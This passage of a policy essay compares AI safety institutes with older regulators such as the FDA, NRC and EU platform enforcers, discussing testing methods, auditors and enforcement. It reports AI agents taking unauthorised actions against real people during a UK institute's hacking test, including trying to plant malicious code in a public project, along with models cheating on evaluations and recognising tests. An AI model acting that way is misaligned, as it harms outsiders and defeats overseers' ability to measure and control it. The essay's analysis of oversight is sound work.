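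In October the president added a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. The force has no budget or legal authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Six parties, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a one-page safety accord with the president, but it has no penalties or deadlines.

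Ferguson does have legal powers in his other job at the FTC, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit tester, over AI agents that escaped from test environments. The UK institute had reported in August that Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. That report would be useful to an investigator, but Stan doesn't connect it to the FTC's investigation. The investigation could also make testers more reluctant to report accidents, since METR is one of its targets.

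Several American federal agencies had banned DeepSeek's app from their staff's devices by the spring of 2025. The centre didn't publish its evaluation of DeepSeek's models until that September, so the published evaluation can't have caused those bans, though it may have helped officials defend them.

The centre's methods could also enter regulation through state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Once NIST finishes the centre's guidance on measuring uplift, a developer could cite it in that explanation. The developer could also describe a different approach, because the law doesn't require any particular test.

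### Institutes near other regulators

South Korea's institute is the closest to a ministry with legal powers. It opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded electronics research centre. The AI Basic Act provides the institute's legal basis and also gives the science ministry its inspection powers. If the ministry suspected that a developer had neglected a serious risk, it could consult its own specialists at the institute.

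In an earlier Korean case, a different authority, the privacy regulator, persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025. Downloads resumed in April after the company made changes. The case concerned where users' personal data went, which a privacy regulator can investigate without measuring what the model can do.

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of a public information technology agency and has published guides to safety evaluation and red teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to test them. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and lets officials investigate and advise, but it sets no fines. Companies may well follow the guides, but they face little legal risk if they don't.

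Singapore's institute is based at a university and works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms and media and publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. The authority's binding powers mostly concern areas other than AI.

Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Two months later, its main AI bill died when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The bill would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and the institute might have helped define and test them.

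Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and gave it the job of helping existing regulators understand AI. A week later, the government published a national plan that relied mainly on existing laws. In May 2026, the institute agreed to share research with its British counterpart, according to AISI. The institute's value to regulators will depend on whether a consumer or privacy authority brings it a real case.

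### Europe's laboratory for online platforms

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency is the closest working parallel to an AI safety institute that serves a regulator. The European Commission opened it in Seville in April 2023 to support the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. Its scientists work for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. Officials in a separate digital policy department run the investigations, and the Commission makes the final decision. The NRC has a similar arrangement, with a separate research office that serves the staff who license reactors.

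The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each year they must assess whether they create serious risks, for example to children or elections, and reduce those they find. They must also pay for an independent audit. The Commission can demand an explanation of a platform's algorithms, order access to its databases and inspect its premises. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

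These powers let scientists check a company's claims in several ways. Suppose a platform says it has stopped recommending videos about extreme dieting to teenagers. The scientists could read its risk assessment and internal test results. They could also set up automated accounts that behave like 14-year-olds and record what the platform shows them over several days. If the two kinds of evidence conflict, the Commission can ask for the underlying data. The company doesn't know which accounts are tests, so it would struggle to do what Volkswagen did and behave well only when tested.

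The Commission's first completed case under the Act involved TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for shopping vouchers. The app appeared in France and Spain in spring 2024. On 22 April, the Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok paused them two days later. In August, TikTok promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding.

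The case took only 105 days, partly because the Commission's legal argument was simple. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing their risks, such as addiction in children. Scientists could help explain why rewards might be addictive, but the Commission didn't need to measure addiction to ask for the missing assessment. The outcome shows that a regulator with scientists and legal powers can act quickly, but not that a laboratory result decided the case.

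A second TikTok case depends more on science. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the main app's design was addictive, pointing to autoplay, an endless feed, frequent notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It cited TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction.

Arianna Sala, Lorenzo Porcaro and Emilia Gómez of the Joint Research Centre had already published a review in 2024 of earlier reviews on social media and teenagers' mental health. The Commission therefore had people who could judge the research and understand TikTok's data, and they probably helped. But the Commission presented the evidence as its own, without saying what the centre had contributed. Its view is also preliminary, and TikTok can reply or offer changes before any final decision.

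The case against X took longer. The Commission opened it in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for three breaches. X had misled users by selling a blue tick that used to mean a verified account, kept an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

Technical staff can help prove breaches like these, for example by timing how long the archive takes to return search results or checking which details are missing, though outsiders can do much of this work too. It was harder to determine whether X's recommendation system spread illegal or misleading material. In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about that system and access to technical interfaces for examining how posts spread. A year later that part of the case was still open, and the Commission extended it to cover X's switch to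 recommendations based on Grok.

The public record of these cases is much less detailed than the NRC's record on crumbling fuel, which includes the question, the answer and the list of research behind the revised guide. The Commission describes the centre's general role in enforcement and announces the results of its cases, but its announcements don't show that a particular test by the centre changed a particular finding. The files are confidential while a case is open, though the accused company has a right to see the evidence. The centre's scientists could therefore be having a large effect that only the Commission and the platforms can see.

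### Is the AI Office building the same link?

The EU AI Office has some of the same elements, but they are more closely integrated. The office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and has its own 36-person evaluation unit, so a tester and an enforcement official can work on the same case without going through another department. The Joint Research Centre supports them with longer-term work on methods.

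For example, the AI Office had to decide how much a company must modify someone else's model before it becomes responsible for the result under the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre published work by outside experts on this question, including the idea of judging a modified model by how much its behaviour had changed. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission instead chose a rough measure based on computation. A company generally takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations.

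Computing power is easier to check than a change in behaviour, but it may be a worse guide to risk, because a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards. The regulator chose a simpler test, but the scientists had at least worked on a question it needed to answer.

The AI Act also lets a panel of up to 60 independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can then evaluate the model. The NRC's advisory committee can recommend research, but it has no comparable way to start an investigation of a product.

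The AI Office will depend on contractors for some tests. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million for help evaluating risks including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Contractors could bring skills that a small unit lacks, but the Office's own staff must still understand the work well enough to defend it against a developer's lawyers.

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August, so there has been little time for a test to lead to a binding decision. However, it can use other institutes' findings without waiting for its own laboratory. Developers of the most advanced models must address cyber risks and loss of control, and the UK institute has already published evidence of both in GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for an explanation and run its own evaluation if the answer was poor. If it then ordered changes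 to the model, it would be using the UK institute's finding for regulation before Britain could.

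## Where does the comparison break down?

Drugs, reactors and cars change slowly, cause harm that scientists can usually measure, and stay the same during testing. Frontier AI models differ in all three respects. Only a few companies make them, and those companies' governments see the models as weapons as well as products.

### Methods that go out of date in months

In 2008 the FDA took about five months to go from the first heparin recall to binding new tests, which was very fast for an older regulator. The NRC spent eight years on its flood guidance and more than 20 getting to routine use of probabilistic risk assessment. AI developers release new models faster than this. Anthropic alone released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and at least two more models in September.

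The tests also become outdated as models improve. Before April 2026, no model had finished any of UK AISI's long simulated network attacks. By early May two had, the second being OpenAI's GPT-5.5. UK AISI has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete alone is doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year project to develop a test. A test built around one-hour tasks would then fail to distinguish between the best models, because they would all get full marks.

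The best reply is that a regulator can settle on a method once and keep updating its inputs. Flu viruses mutate, so manufacturers have to update their vaccines most years. The FDA treats each new version as a change of strain in a product it has already approved, so it doesn't ask for a full set of clinical trials. Its scientists also help prepare the reference materials that laboratories use to measure the vaccine's strength. When a new pandemic strain appeared in April 2009, the agency approved four vaccines against it by mid-September.

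An AI regulator could similarly approve a testing procedure and let its scientists replace the tasks used in it. The UK institute's Inspect software already separates the procedure from the tasks. The institute has also released optstop, a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and uses the computing time where results are less certain.

But the shortcut for flu vaccines, in which laboratories check how much of a particular viral protein a dose contains, depends on decades of experience connecting that amount to protection. Nobody has that much experience interpreting an AI model's test scores.

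### What does a score predict?

An emissions laboratory measures grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. People argue about how low the limit should be, but they agree on what comes out of the exhaust and that it harms the lungs. A hacking test measures how many tasks a model completes, but how much harm the model could do also depends on many other factors.

Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year to break into small firms and 1% succeed, resulting in two break-ins. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, there will be six. If it also doubles the number of attempts, there will be 12. But if the firms use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses, the number could fall below two. A capability test can help estimate the 3%, but not how many people will try or how quickly the firms will fix their systems.

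A test score is also only a minimum estimate of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success rate supports predictions about similar tasks under similar conditions, but that it is unclear how far an ability carries over to other settings.

UK AISI is fairly open about the gaps in its own tests, which don't all bias its results in the same direction. It found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass may not show the skill being tested. It also found that its caps on computing power affect how fast the field seems to be advancing. In another experiment, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite countermeasures, so a model may be able to recognise a test, as Volkswagen's software did. The government's announcement of the institute's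 trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use".

The problem is worst for loss of control. The EPA could compare Volkswagen's emissions with a numerical limit, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its operators. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" safety, because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to check.

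The science in older fields is less settled than this contrast suggests, though. OSHA's estimates of how many workers would get silicosis at the old dust limit differed more than tenfold, and two groups of scientists drew opposite conclusions about BPA from the same rats. Drug regulators have also relied on measurements that turned out to be misleading. In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave them to people who had survived a heart attack, expecting fewer deaths. In 1989 a trial funded by the US government's heart institute found that patients taking the drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

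The trial settled the question because researchers could count deaths. AI testers can't run a trial of a real attack on a power grid, so they may never get such a clear answer about the worst risks. They can instead give two groups a harmless stand-in task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Developing such studies is ordinary regulatory science, and the older agencies had to do it in their own fields.

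In the meantime, testers can make sure their uncertain results are useful for a decision. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking who will use a result and which findings would change what that person does next. This resembles an NRC user need request, except that the French evaluators may have to assume who the user will be. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole AI systems as people use them, instead of the model alone. Both pieces appear in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a report on a July meeting of the international network of institutes. The network has also finished its first guidance on making different evaluators' results comparable.

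### When the test itself can do damage

Unlike a car in a crash laboratory, an AI agent with an internet connection can cause harm outside the test, as the UK institute discovered last summer.

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Within about an hour they had stopped the test and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, explains that the testers had run a challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer rejected it. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

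The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of anything. It admitted that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran. Some of the task instructions were also faulty and led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed.

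The institute asked readers to be cautious about the results. It couldn't say how likely this behaviour was in other conditions, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. But in several cases, it said, only an alert human had prevented something worse.

It then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, though some of the security work was still to come. After Claude models got into live systems, Anthropic stopped outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for about a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security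 breach incidents* (2026), so private testers had to wait too.

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are a closer precedent than crash-test laboratories. British laboratories, including government ones, must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, before they start work on the most dangerous pathogens, and its inspectors visit them.

Britain learned the value of an outside inspector from a foot-and-mouth outbreak in August 2007. The virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. A publicly funded research institute shared the site with a private vaccine company. The environment department licensed and inspected the site and was also one of the institute's main customers. After an independent review criticised this arrangement, the Health and Safety Executive took over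 the inspections.

The AI Security Institute has no equivalent inspector. It decided for itself to run, pause and resume the test. To its credit, it plans an independent review by METR, but no law required one. Australia's cyber security agency has since published *Securing AI testing environments*, which tells organisations to limit what agents can reach, rehearse emergency shutdowns and avoid relying on a model's built-in safeguards. This guidance is sensible but voluntary. Researchers at RUSI, a London defence think tank, found that there is no common framework for giving outside testers access to models or taking it away, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

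So the danger is a reason to inspect AI testers, and the older precedents are still relevant. But even with good inspectors, a virologist usually knows roughly how a virus spreads before choosing a laboratory for it, while AI testers have to choose their precautions before they know what the model can do, because the test is meant to find that out. They therefore have to plan for a more capable model than they expect.

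The danger can also begin before a product is on sale. Developers use unreleased models in their own work, sometimes with wide access to company systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. A test a few weeks before launch would come too late to catch these. Drug regulation offers a partial answer. An American company must apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and then normally wait 30 days in case the agency objects. The FDA can require this because giving someone a drug is an obvious step, but a developer may start using a new model internally gradually, while it is still training it.

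### A few companies with military customers

The FDA oversees hundreds of drug companies and can still work with the rest if it loses the goodwill of one, whereas an AI institute that loses the cooperation of a single leading developer can no longer see a large part of its field. Testers, developers and ministers also tend to know one another, and findings are hard to anonymize when only two or three companies could have built the model.

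Nuclear power is the nearest precedent. Four companies designed nearly all of America's commercial reactors, and the technology came out of a weapons programme. Private companies couldn't own reactors until 1954. For the next 20 years, the Atomic Energy Commission oversaw civilian plants while also producing material for bombs. Congress then split it up and gave oversight of civilian plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which doesn't license the Navy's reactors.

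That history shows that a government can build a civilian regulator for a technology that its military cares about. It also shows why AI will be harder. A submarine's reactor and a power station are separate machines, so Congress could treat them separately. AI has no civilian version that a regulator could oversee alone, because the same model can draft a school's newsletter and search an enemy's network for weaknesses.

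AI test results can also be sensitive for military reasons. Data on how nuclear fuel behaves in an accident is of little use to an enemy, and regulators have shared such research across borders for decades. But a model's score on a hacking test is also a measure of military strength. When the British and American institutes jointly found in July that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models, they were assessing both a product's risks and a rival country's progress.

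Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could benefit from this rivalry, because its institute belongs to neither of the AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker. That may work for research on shared problems, such as how to trace what AI agents have done. It seems less likely to work for tests of unreleased models, since the US government showed in September that it could interrupt Britain's supply of them.

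The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and normally reassigns them after seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. A government could put inspectors inside every leading AI developer for far less, because there are few such companies. Developers are currently inviting in private evaluators instead.

### Could private evaluators do the job?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the British research organisation GovAI, supports the idea because many risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally, which an outside tester can't see. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators working on those terms could learn things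 that neither government institute is known to have seen.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun, and that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which usually choose the evaluator, the subject and the timetable. Private testers therefore share the institutes' main weakness, dependence on developers' cooperation, and often need the company's money as well. Britain's Building Research Establishment misreported a fire test for a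 client after it was privatised, which is a warning about that financial dependence.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a way to keep auditors from depending financially on the developers they evaluate. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from participating developers, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers couldn't choose a lenient auditor, and auditors wouldn't lose their next contract for reporting problems. This goes further than US financial auditing, where a government-supervised board inspects the auditors but each company still hires its own.

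The federation prefers private auditors partly because it thinks government agencies are losing their independence. It cites the Supreme Court cases *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent commissions. The worry is reasonable after what happened to the EPA's scientists. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so a president who wanted friendlier audits could pressure it instead. The fees would also be optional, so a developer that disliked its auditor could presumably leave.

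Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves work for organisations that evaluate AI, are more cautious about what private verification can deliver. In the scheme they discuss, an "independent verification organisation" is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. They want each finding to cover only a particular version of a system in a particular use. A hospital that bought a tool built on a verified model would still need to know whether anyone had checked the tool itself, and an updated model would need a new review. Such findings would be less misleading than a general safety certificate, but they would require many reviews.

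American states have started to legislate before anyone has settled such questions. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation but doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators. Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate draft bill would give most of the licensing to the US centre, giving it a regulatory job for the first time.

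### What only a government laboratory can do

The usual argument for testing AI inside government is that only a government has the relevant secrets. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out private testers with security clearances. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security information in their tests, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and Britain's defence laboratory. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* makes the same argument, since developers don't know everything a spy agency knows about real attackers. But Sandia, the laboratory that burned cables for the NRC, does nuclear weapons work even though a contractor manages it. A government could hire AI testers in a similar way, although it would still need its own experts to decide what the testers should look for and who should be told the results.

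Governments also can't contract out the judgement of which risks are serious enough to justify restrictions. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need verification, and would bar verifiers from deciding which risks call for regulation. An official who makes that decision needs someone to explain what a test result means and how far to trust it. A private evaluator can help, but it may hope to be paid for the extra tests a new rule would require.

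Someone must also check the auditors. Illinois, or a federal clearinghouse, could have government scientists rerun part of each audit without telling the auditors in advance which part, much as the EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory repeats some of the carmakers' tests. Reading the auditors' reports wouldn't be enough, because a weak test can still produce a well-written report. The scientists would need access to the models, computing power and recent practice at running such tests. If a government closed its laboratory because private firms had taken over the testing, it would find it hard to tell which firms tested well.
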